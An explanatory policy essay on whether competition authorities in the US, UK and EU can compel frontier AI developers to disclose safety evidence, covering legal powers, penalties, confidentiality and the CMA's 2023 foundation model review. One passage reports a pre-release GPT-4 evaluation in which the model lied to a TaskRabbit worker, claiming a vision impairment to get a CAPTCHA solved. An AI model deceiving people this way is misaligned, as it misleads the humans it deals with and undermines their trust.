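# Competition authorities' market inquiries as a model for gathering evidence on frontier AI risks

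## What market inquiries are and why frontier AI raises the same need for information

A competition authority is a public body whose job is to keep firms competing for customers. It pursues cartels, in which rivals secretly agree on prices, and tries to stop mergers that would leave buyers with too little choice. Many authorities also protect consumers from deception and unfair treatment. The United Kingdom's competition authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the European Union's is the European Commission. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share the job.

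Besides investigating particular firms, competition authorities sometimes study a whole market. They ask the firms in it how it works, often with the legal power to compel an answer, and they can do so without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. This last feature interests people who worry about advanced AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems know much more about the dangers of those systems than outsiders do, and a government that waits for a crime or a disaster before asking about them may be too late.

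### General inquiries and enforcement investigations

A market can serve people badly even when every firm in it obeys the law. Customers may stay with a poor supplier because switching is a nuisance, a platform may keep its lead because everyone's friends already use it, and a rule made for another purpose may keep new firms out. The CMA's (2026) guidance on how it examines markets lists inertia, lock-in, network effects and government policy among the things its staff look at, along with prices, profits and quality. Most of these problems leave the authority with nobody to prosecute, and it has to find out what is happening before it can propose a remedy.

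Official inquiries come in two kinds. A general inquiry studies an industry or practice and needs no suspected breach of law. An enforcement investigation examines whether particular firms have broken the law. Both can require firms to answer long lists of questions, so they differ in why the authority is asking.

The CMA has three general instruments. The lightest is the market review, a short assessment that relies on information firms volunteer. A market study is a fuller inquiry into how a market works, for which the CMA can compel evidence. It usually ends in a report and recommendations, and the law allows twelve months for it. A market investigation goes deeper and can take 18 months, plus an extension of up to six. At the end, the CMA can impose binding changes on firms, called remedies, without finding that any firm broke the law. vLex's *The UK's New Market Studies And Market Investigations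 Regime*, a legal commentary from the regime's early years, notes that remedies can include making companies sell parts of their businesses. Its examples of markets then under investigation are private health care, cement and company audits.

The European Commission's counterpart is the sector inquiry, a general inquiry into a sector of the economy or a type of agreement.

In the United States, the FTC can compel written answers by issuing an order under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The U.S. Code words this power broadly, allowing the agency to require "reports or answers in writing to specific questions". In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) explains that it can use 6(b) orders for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, and that it can publish parts of what it learns when this serves the public interest. It gives the example of a 2016 report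 on patent assertion entities, firms that earn money by demanding payment for the use of patents they hold.

A civil investigative demand is a compulsory demand for documents, answers or testimony in a US enforcement investigation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, such an investigation seeks to establish whether someone "is or has been engaged in" unfair or deceptive practices. Because this wording covers only present and past conduct, it excludes a danger that may arise with next year's AI model, though it could cover a misleading statement about that danger.

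| Instrument | Authority | Needs a suspected breach of law? | Must firms answer? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market review | CMA | No | No | Advice, recommendations, a deeper inquiry |
| Market study | CMA | No | Yes, where the CMA uses its powers | Advice, recommendations, a deeper inquiry |
| Market investigation | CMA | No | Yes, where the CMA uses its powers | Binding remedies |
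| Sector inquiry | European Commission | No | Yes, where the Commission uses its powers | A report, separate enforcement cases |
| 6(b) order | FTC | No | Yes | A report, separate enforcement cases |
| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Yes | Yes | A complaint or court action |

Market studies and enforcement overlap. After its market study of housebuilding, the CMA opened an enforcement investigation under the Competition Act 1998 into concerns the study had raised. The FTC's memo presents the 6(b) order as an investigative tool first and a means of study second. A respondent, the firm or body that receives an information request, therefore has good reason to involve its lawyers even when nobody has accused it of anything.

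### Frontier AI models and their risks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the group changes within months.

One risk is misuse. A model that can find flaws in software can help someone break into a hospital's or a power company's computers, and a model with good knowledge of biology might help someone make a weapon. Another risk is that people could lose control of AI, either because a system acts against the wishes of the people running it or because AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that nobody follows what is happening. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting a model's aims to match what its makers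 intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

Frontier AI can also harm users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or harmful encouragement to a person in distress. This risk is the closest to a competition authority's ordinary work. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test suits harmful consumer products but is much harder to apply to a company's internal research programme, which may not involve consumers at all.

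Market inquiries also tend to start from measurable outcomes, such as prices and profits, and the worst AI risks have so far produced few of these. But under the CMA's guidance, a lack of historical data does not by itself prevent staff from reaching conclusions, and they need not make precise predictions, for instance about whether a particular innovation will happen. The guidance also provides for narrower, quicker work where a market is young and an answer is urgent. Authorities that study new industries are used to working with limited evidence, but they need access to the evidence that exists.

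### The facts that firms hold

Most of what an overseer would want to know about a frontier model sits with its developer:

- The results of model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, so that testers can measure how much the model raises their rate of success.
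- Safeguards: the filters, refusals and account checks that stand between a dangerous capability and a customer, and how often they fail.
- Incidents, including near misses that appear only in the firm's own logs.
- Internal use of unreleased models. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it.
- Security, above all how well the firm guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by outsiders or its own staff.
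- Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. Outsiders have used it as a rough guide to capability.

Some developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public can read these thresholds, but whether a given model has reached one depends on test results that the developer may never share outside the company.

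Developers' internal use of AI can be hard for outsiders to assess. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met when overall capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Colleagues at METR had spent months investigating with deep access to the company, but Cotra took no part and had not seen the unredacted report. A developer and a well-informed outsider therefore disagree about whether a safety threshold has been met, and some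 of the evidence that could settle the matter may be in the redacted parts of the report.

### Two disclosures from late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI opened part of its private record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining scores of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The score, which researchers call loss or log-perplexity, is the model's average surprise at a text it has not seen before:

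*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower *L* means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of *L*. A perplexity of eight means the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured all its models on one fixed sample of its own code.

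Within two days, outsiders had fitted a line with one bend, in February 2026, to the scores of the released models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. If that reading is right, progress at one of the leading developers had sped up sharply nine months before the public had a figure for it.

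This reading has critics. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score ignores everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have changed the scores, and it admits that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement; Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. An official with the power to ask follow-up questions could request the same scores on a larger sample, while everyone else has to wait and see whether OpenAI publishes more.

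Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this worry. A firm that discloses alone is the only one put at this disadvantage, which largely explains why, in Kaplan's words, labs "rarely share this kind of data". A compulsory request to every leading developer at once would spread the disadvantage among them, and an authority could spare them much of it by keeping their answers confidential.

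Kaplan replied twelve days after OpenAI's release with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The next day, backslashN (2026) began a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform*. There, the commenter Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of how many of Nvidia's H100 chips were used to train the first Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 to about 25,000.

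An error of that size matters beyond the forum. backslashN pointed out that many proposed international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which gives less protection if a frontier model needs less compute than the proposals assume. Nesov answered that much depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more. Both points are fair, and both concern how much compute frontier models use, which Anthropic could look up for its own models.

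Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the companies measured loss on different datasets, so their published curves also can't be compared directly. Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect large gains in capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An authority that asked only for pretraining loss would have concluded that little had changed, so it would need staff or advisers who knew to ask for capability scores too.

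AI firms might fill this gap voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. It reports figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This is more than most industries volunteer, and it somewhat weakens the case for compulsion. But Anthropic chooses the measures and invites the evaluators, and a competitor with worse figures need not do the same.

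### Four questions for any inquiry

The value of an official inquiry depends on what it could obtain beyond these voluntary disclosures and what anyone could then do with that information. One factor is whether the inquiry can compel answers or must rely on goodwill. Speed also matters, because the frontier models may change during a twelve-month study. A third factor is whether the inquiry can obtain technical facts, such as the result of a particular test on an unreleased model, or will collect descriptions of company policy instead. The last is what action can follow, which could be a report, a recommendation to government, a binding remedy or a court case.

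## What the law lets authorities demand

Legislatures grant the power to compel answers for particular purposes, and its usefulness for AI safety depends on what those purposes are. For example, a competition authority might want to know how well a developer protects the weights of its strongest model from theft, when the developer uses that model only for internal research. The question has no direct bearing on prices, rivals or consumer contracts. American law probably lets the authority ask it anyway, but British and EU law probably do not.

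### Section 6(b) in the United States

Under section 6(b), the FTC can send an order to any person, partnership or corporation whose business affects commerce, which covers almost every business in the country. It can ask about the recipient's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and about its relations with other firms. The FTC sets the deadline, which must be reasonable, and can demand answers under oath. But the section provides only for reports and written answers. The FTC must use its other powers to question a witness, and nothing in the section lets its staff enter a laboratory or run their own tests on a model.

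Banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all comers) are exempt from the FTC's demands for information. No leading AI developer falls into these categories. A 1973 proviso, described in the notes to govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, still lets the FTC question banks and carriers when it is studying another industry, so in a study of AI it could ask a bank how it uses a frontier model.

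The FTC can study the insurance business only at the request of the Senate or House commerce committee, which would hamper any attempt to ask insurers what they know about losses from AI. Nonprofits, such as a charity that evaluates models, might contest an order because the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members.

#### How much justification the FTC needs

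The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). Salt producers had refused an FTC order to report in detail on how they were obeying an earlier order against them. The US Supreme Court sided with the agency, comparing it to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court added that an inquiry could still exceed the agency's power if it were too sweeping and too unrelated to the matter at hand.

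This test is easy to meet, but the facts favoured the FTC, which was checking compliance with its own order. In an earlier dispute, closer to a general inquiry, the FTC had ordered coal and steel companies to file monthly reports on their business. According to vLex's *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace Co*, the stated purposes included publishing the facts, reporting to Congress and recommending new laws. The companies sued to stop the orders. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether those purposes justified the orders. It held that the companies should have waited for the Attorney General to take them to court and raised their objections there.

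#### The ten-person threshold

The Paperwork Reduction Act limits how many firms the FTC can question quickly. An agency needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons outside the federal government. The agency must invite public comment for 60 days, then submit its plan to OMB and publish a second notice. OMB has up to 60 days to decide, so even a smooth clearance takes about four months. For its study of patent assertion entities, the FTC published its plan in September 2013 and received clearance in August 2014. The commissioners can override an OMB refusal by majority vote. Nobody can be penalised for ignoring questions that an agency sent without the required clearance.

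The Act exempts investigations of specific firms but not general investigations of "an entire industry", which a study of frontier AI would be. The simple way to avoid the Act's requirements is to send nine orders or fewer, and there are few enough frontier developers for that to work. But OMB's regulations presume that questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry involve ten or more persons, even if fewer receive them. An order to the six leading developers might trigger this presumption if frontier AI counts as its own industry. If the industry is AI as a whole, the FTC would have a good argument against the presumption, since hundreds of companies build models. The FTC would be wise to settle this before sending any orders.

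#### Penalties and publication

The fines for failing to answer the FTC are small. A company that misses the deadline has 30 days after a notice of default to respond, and then owes a daily fine. Congress set the fine at $100, and inflation adjustments had raised it to just under $700 by 2025. A full year of fines would come to about $255,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The courts can apply more pressure, because the FTC can ask the Attorney General to seek an order compelling an answer, and a company that disobeys the order risks being held in contempt. Wilfully giving a false answer is a crime.

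Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish its findings and make recommendations to Congress, but the agency cannot publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Authorities usually protect such information by combining the answers of many firms, but this works badly for frontier AI. If five developers report their training compute and one used three times as much as the rest, readers will guess which one, even from an anonymous chart.

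Section 6(f) also allows the FTC to share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body, but it does not enforce any law. The FTC therefore could not simply give the center confidential material, though it could probably bring in the center's experts to help with an FTC study.

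#### Whether section 6(b) reaches a pure safety question

Section 6(b) probably lets the FTC ask how a company protects its most valuable asset. The subjects it lists are not confined to unfair or anticompetitive conduct, and they include a company's "management" and "practices", which plainly cover such protection. The FTC's power to recommend legislation also makes little sense if it can study only what is already illegal.

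The counterargument is that a 6(b) order about AI safety alone could fail the first part of the *Morton Salt* test. A judge could hold that an agency charged with protecting competition and consumers has no authority over national security or loss of control, however broad the wording of one section. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. No court has ruled on such an order, so a careful FTC would give each specification (a numbered question or document request) some link to business practice.

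Other parts of the US government have more suitable powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* places the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising ones, but lists the Defense Production Act first. Section 705 of that Act lets the president collect information for the national defence. The Department of Commerce has mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to require ongoing reports from developers on training, the security of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order covered the question in the test case and needed no market-related justification. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

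### Market studies and investigations in the United Kingdom

Section 5 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* gives the CMA a general function of gathering information and keeping it under review. According to the Act's official notes, this covers competition and consumer matters and may involve research, so that the CMA knows enough to do its job. The CMA can start a review under section 5 with little formality, but this section alone does not let it force anyone to reply.

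Once the CMA publishes a market study notice, *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 174* (2002) lets it use compulsory powers to assist the study. The study's purpose must be to consider whether something about the supply of goods or services in the UK "has or may have effects adverse to the interests of consumers". The words "may have" allow the CMA to consider effects that have not yet occurred. It can call any person to give evidence, require any person to produce documents, and require any business to supply "estimates, forecasts, returns or other information". Forecasts would be valuable in an inquiry into AI, because a developer's internal estimate of when its models will be able to do the work of its researchers may be the best evidence anyone has.

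The CMA can make a market investigation reference only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The reference opens a market investigation, a deeper inquiry that allows the same kinds of demand. An independent group drawn from a panel of outside experts decides the case.

#### Deadlines and foreign companies

Statutory deadlines protect firms from endless inquiries but also give them grounds to litigate. In June 2021 the CMA opened a market study of mobile phone platforms. A year later it proposed a market investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming, which it began in November 2022. Apple objected that the CMA should have made the proposal within six months of starting the study. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, agreed in March 2023 and quashed the decision to open the investigation. The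 CMA lost eight months before the Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in November 2023, holding that missing the deadline did not remove the CMA's general power to refer a market for investigation.

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so it matters a great deal whether the CMA can demand evidence from companies abroad. In January 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that it could do so in an enforcement investigation into the recycling of old cars. The CMA had sent demands to the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen as well as to their British subsidiaries. The parents argued that the CMA could not compel a foreign company with no presence of its own in the UK, and the lower courts agreed. The Court of Appeal overturned those decisions, reasoning that the power extends to the whole business group under investigation, and that the CMA would struggle to pursue international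 cartels if companies could put evidence out of reach by keeping it abroad.

That ruling concerned section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, which applies when the CMA suspects a breach of competition law. It supports a broad reading of the market study powers but does not settle the question. Parliament has since dealt with much of the problem in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which expressly allows the CMA to send information notices to people and companies abroad, chiefly those with a UK connection. A developer that sells subscriptions to British customers would struggle to deny such a connection, though a foreign laboratory with no British business might be able to.

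#### Penalties and confidentiality

The 2024 Act also raised the fines for ignoring the CMA. The old maximum was £30,000, plus £15,000 a day. The CMA can now fine a business up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion, that means up to £200 million, plus up to about £2.7 million a day.

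Fines based on turnover have less effect on a research laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a government proposal to address this problem in a related area, Competition Act cases, by letting the CMA fine businesses with no turnover or unrepresentative turnover up to £300,000. That would still be a small sum for a well-funded AI company.

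Part 9 of the Enterprise Act bars the CMA from disclosing information it obtained about a business through its official functions, for as long as the business exists, unless an exception applies. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to two years. The exceptions allow disclosure with consent, to help the CMA carry out its own functions (which is how it can publish reports), or to help other bodies perform functions under certain listed laws. Before disclosing anything, the CMA must consider whether this would harm the public interest or a firm's legitimate business interests, and how much disclosure is necessary. The CMA's 2024 draft transparency policy adds further rules to take into account, including data protection and freedom of information law.

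The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models, is in much the same position as its American counterpart. The CMA could ask it to help interpret a developer's answers, because this would serve the CMA's own study. Sharing the answers for the institute's separate safety work would be much harder to justify under Part 9, because the institute is not a regulator with functions under the listed laws. Ministers could add to the list, which would be one of the easier reforms.

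#### Whether the UK powers reach a pure safety question

The CMA's powers probably do not extend to risks such as the theft and misuse of an unreleased model. A section 5 review must relate to the CMA's functions, a market study to the interests of consumers, and a market investigation to competition. If someone stole an unreleased model and used it to attack a power station, consumers would suffer along with everyone else, but it would be hard to describe this as an effect of the supply of goods or services. The CMA itself is modest about its remit. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) said that consumer protection law applies to such products and that they also have implications for other regimes, such as data protection and financial services.

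The Enterprise Act does let the business secretary intervene in a market study or market investigation on national security grounds and have the CMA examine that issue alongside competition. The CMA could then ask about stolen weights in an inquiry already under way for market reasons, but this power would not justify opening one.

#### The state of the UK reforms

The government wants to replace market studies and market investigations with a single procedure. It consulted on the change in January 2026, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced a Competition Reform Bill to make it. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the two current stages can together take more than three years, and the government wants the new reviews to take at most 18 to 24 months. Committees of the CMA's board, with outside experts, would replace the independent panel groups. Critics worry that board members will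 lack the time for detailed work, and that decisions could become or appear more political. The CMA supports most of the package in its response to the *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*.

The most interesting proposal for AI would change the legal test. Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* describes a plan to replace the present test for remedies, an adverse effect on competition, with a single test, an adverse effect on consumers. The CMA could then impose remedies on a chatbot market where firms compete fiercely but the products still harm people. In May, Norton Rose Fulbright regarded the choice of test as unsettled. The consultation also proposed stronger powers to investigate algorithms.

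None of this had become law by late 2026. At the end of October, officials were still analysing the feedback, according to the web page for the UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The existing procedures still apply, though few authorities use them. Several sector regulators share the CMA's powers over markets, but the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records that only the CMA actively used them during the year, for a market investigation of cloud services and a market study of civil engineering.

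### Sector inquiries in the European Union

Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission open a sector inquiry when price rigidity, the trend of trade between member states or "other circumstances" suggest that competition may be restricted or distorted. The Commission can request information from undertakings (entities engaged in economic activity) and their associations.

The Commission can seek information through a simple request or a formal decision. A respondent need not answer a simple request, but can be fined for a misleading answer. A formal decision makes an answer compulsory. The maximum penalties are similar to the new British ones. The Commission can impose penalties of up to 1% of annual turnover for incorrect or misleading information in reply to a decision, and up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel a complete answer.

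Article 17 also goes further than its American and British counterparts by allowing inspections. Officials can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. The Commission opened its inquiry into the pharmaceutical industry in January 2008 with surprise inspections of drug companies. At an AI company, officials might find test results and internal messages that the company had left out of its written answers. But they would still be searching for records, and would need considerable expertise to know which ones to copy.

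#### The duty to give reasons

The Commission must explain why it needs the information it demands. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information from a cement company in a cartel investigation. The Commission had sent a very long questionnaire covering many kinds of information, but its reasons for asking were so brief, vague and generic that neither the company nor the judges could tell whether the information was necessary. The Court was especially strict because the Commission had already been investigating for more than two years and should have been able to describe its suspicions more precisely.

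The case arose from an enforcement investigation. In a sector inquiry, the Commission has no suspected infringement to describe, so it could reasonably be less specific at the start. It would still have to show how each group of questions relates to competition in the sector. If it sent a long list of questions about bioweapon evaluations with one sentence about competition in AI at the top, it would risk the same result.

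The law also limits what the Commission can do with the answers it receives. Article 28 of the regulation allows it to use information from a sector inquiry only for the purpose for which the information was collected. The Commission's competition enforcers therefore cannot freely pass a developer's answers to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, even though both are part of the Commission. The Commission may publish a report but must protect business secrets.

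#### Whether Article 17 reaches a pure safety question

In a sector inquiry, the European Commission can request only the information it needs to apply the EU's rules against anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. It therefore cannot demand information about how a single laboratory secures its model weights, which is unrelated to those rules. It could ask about an agreement among developers to delay or weaken safety testing, since that could restrict competition on quality.

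Unlike the FTC and CMA, the Commission also has no general consumer protection route under Article 17. It currently coordinates national authorities in consumer cases and cannot enforce the rules itself. In November 2026 it proposed powers to investigate large cases directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and the member states still have to discuss the proposal. Even if they adopt it, the new powers would cover only suspected violations, so the Commission could not use them for general inquiries.

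#### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission is also revising the regulation, and sought views between 10 July and 2 October 2025, according to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. Companies complained about the cost of answering information requests; Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* mentions large data collections, outside lawyers and IT forensics. Hogan Lovells reports that respondents widely considered the deadlines too short but disagreed over whether the Commission should have an express power to order firms to preserve evidence. Such a power would be useful in AI, where a company may routinely delete the logs that show how a model behaved.

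MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports a Commission presentation that scheduled the proposal for the third quarter of 2026 and agreement among member states for 2027 or later. No proposal appears to have been published by early December 2026. Any sector inquiry into AI would therefore have to use the 2003 rules for at least the next year.

### The powers compared

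| | FTC: 6(b) order | CMA: market study or market investigation | European Commission: sector inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | A subject within the FTC's authority | Possible harm to consumers (study); suspected harm to competition (investigation) | Signs that competition may be restricted |
| Who must answer | Almost any business, with exceptions such as banks | Any person for documents and testimony; any business for other information | Undertakings and their associations, if the Commission adopts a decision |
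| What it can obtain | Written reports and answers | Documents, testimony, estimates and forecasts | Information, agreements, inspections of business premises |
| Time limit on the inquiry | None, but identical questions to ten or more persons need clearance | 12 months (study); 18 months plus up to 6 (investigation) | None |
| Penalty for not answering | Under $700 a day, and a possible court order | Up to 1% of turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover to force an answer; up to 1% of turnover for a false one |
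| Publication | No trade secrets or confidential commercial information | As Part 9 allows | A report without business secrets |
| Reaches safety with no market angle? | Probably, but untested | Probably not | No |

Most safety questions are more closely tied to the market than the one about an unreleased model's weights. If a developer advertises its security to customers, whether the claims are true is a consumer matter. If it uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, it may gain a lead that no rival can close, which is a competition matter. An authority could ask about both in good faith, and the answers would tell it a good deal about safety. But the company's lawyers will look for a link to the market in every specification, so the officials who draft the order should write down the market reason for each one before they send it.

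## Reviews built on consultation: the CMA's foundation model review and similar studies

The easiest way for an authority to learn about an industry is to ask for help. The CMA did this in its 2023 review of foundation models. These are AI models that learn from vast amounts of data and that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include frontier models. The review led to a report of more than 120 pages, and as far as the public record shows, the CMA did not compel anyone to answer questions.

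### How the CMA ran its review

The CMA picked out foundation models in 2022 through horizon scanning, its search for technologies that might later cause problems. In March 2023 a government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including one on safety, security and robustness. On 4 May the CMA opened its review with a short launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). It wanted to know how foundation model developers compete, how the models might affect competition in other markets such as search, and what risks the models pose to consumers.

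Anyone could send in a submission until 2 June, about four weeks after the review was launched. The CMA also planned to send short information requests to AI labs, suppliers of computing power and data, customers, investors and academics, and to hold one-to-one meetings. It published its full report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September, after consulting more than 70 developers, other businesses, consumer groups and academics. The review took four and a half months, compared with the twelve months the law allows for a market study.

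The launch document does not name the legal power behind the review. The law firms Akin, in *UK CMA Review Of Competition And Consumer Protection Considerations In Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Bristows, in *The CMA puts AI under the microscope* (2023), identified it as section 5 of the Enterprise Act. Bristows called the choice "a rare move". The CMA never issued the market study notice that would have given it compulsory powers, so companies were free to ignore its information requests.

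The CMA still had some leverage because, as Akin noted, the review could lead to a market study and then a market investigation with binding remedies. But firms also had a reason to be careful, because the CMA warned that it might use what they told it in competition or consumer cases, or pass it to other regulators, within the limits of the Enterprise Act's confidentiality rules. A developer that had found something alarming in its own tests had no duty to mention it, and could harm its own interests by doing so.

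### What developers need and who controls it

Most developers had trained their models mainly on public text and images from the web. The CMA cited research suggesting that high-quality public text could run out within three years, which would make private collections such as academic journals and image libraries more valuable. Some owners, including Reddit and Stack Overflow, were starting to charge for their data or raising their prices. Search companies might also have an advantage, because websites that want to appear in search results are less likely to block their crawlers. One respondent estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the standard of a search index would cost tens of millions of dollars.

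Computing power was also scarce. Nvidia led the market for AI chips, and developers without their own data centres mostly rented capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, sometimes waiting six to nine months for it. The CMA quoted outside estimates of about $4 million to train Meta's LLaMA model and more than $100 million to develop GPT-4, but researchers had adapted existing open models for as little as $100.

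Partnerships with cloud companies gave developers cheaper computing power and priority access to it, and some respondents considered such a partnership "critically important". Microsoft, for example, had reportedly invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. The CMA saw a risk that companies active at several levels of the industry would restrict rivals' access to models or computing power to favour their own products.

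Expertise had moved from universities to companies, which hired 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41% in 2011. Money was less of a barrier than the CMA might have feared. The French start-up Mistral, for example, raised $113 million when it was four weeks old.

### Safety within a consumer remit

The launch document lists seven areas that the CMA did not propose to focus on. The list begins with the risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and "wider issues of AI alignment". The others are effects on jobs, online safety rules, intellectual property, data protection, public investment in computing, and a detailed assessment of the chip supply.

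The CMA said that its remit was competition and consumer protection, and that other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with these subjects. Cooley's *CMA Review Could Help Shape UK's AI Landscape* (2023), another law firm's commentary, also found the narrow scope consistent with the CMA's mandate. This division of labour was sensible in 2023, when the government was setting up a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, which later became the AI Security Institute, and preparing to host an international summit on AI safety. But it meant that the CMA, the official body with the most experience of questioning whole industries, did not ask the AI industry about its gravest risks.

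The exclusion did not cover alignment issues that affect consumers. The CMA said it would examine whether business practices and incentives were leading to "accurate and safe foundation models" that complied with consumer law. It could therefore consider a good deal of evidence about how models behave.

The CMA's review focused most on false answers. One study estimated that ChatGPT fabricated unverifiable information in response to about 11.4% of user queries. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of British users of generative AI wrongly believed that it is always factually correct. OpenAI had also warned that a more truthful model can be more dangerous in one respect, because people stop checking its answers.

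The CMA also considered manipulation. It cited an experiment with 1,500 participants, in which people who had used an opinionated writing assistant were considerably more likely to agree with its opinions in a later survey. It also described a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The CMA noted that the testers did not have the final version of the model, whose extra safeguards might have prevented this. Tests for deception are common in frontier safety research, and this one fell within the CMA's remit because misleading people is a consumer problem.

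The CMA also made a market argument for independent testing. If academics and auditors lack sufficient access to models, they cannot develop good measures of quality. Customers then cannot compare models on reliability, and developers have less reason to compete on it. An authority could use the same argument to justify asking developers whom they allow to test their models and on what terms.

Responsibility for harm can be hard to assign when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it. Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* identifies one clear rule in the CMA's discussion, which is that a business that sells consumers digital content made with someone else's model cannot contract out of its duties under the Consumer Rights Act.

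The CMA listed misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment among the wider risks. It accepted that competition might not produce enough investment in safety, in which case it thought wider safety regulation might be needed. It also acknowledged a conflict with its own goals, since open models help smaller firms compete but are easier for criminals to exploit. It recommended investing in institutions that would let more people, including regulators, study and audit the models.

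### Uncertainties without probabilities

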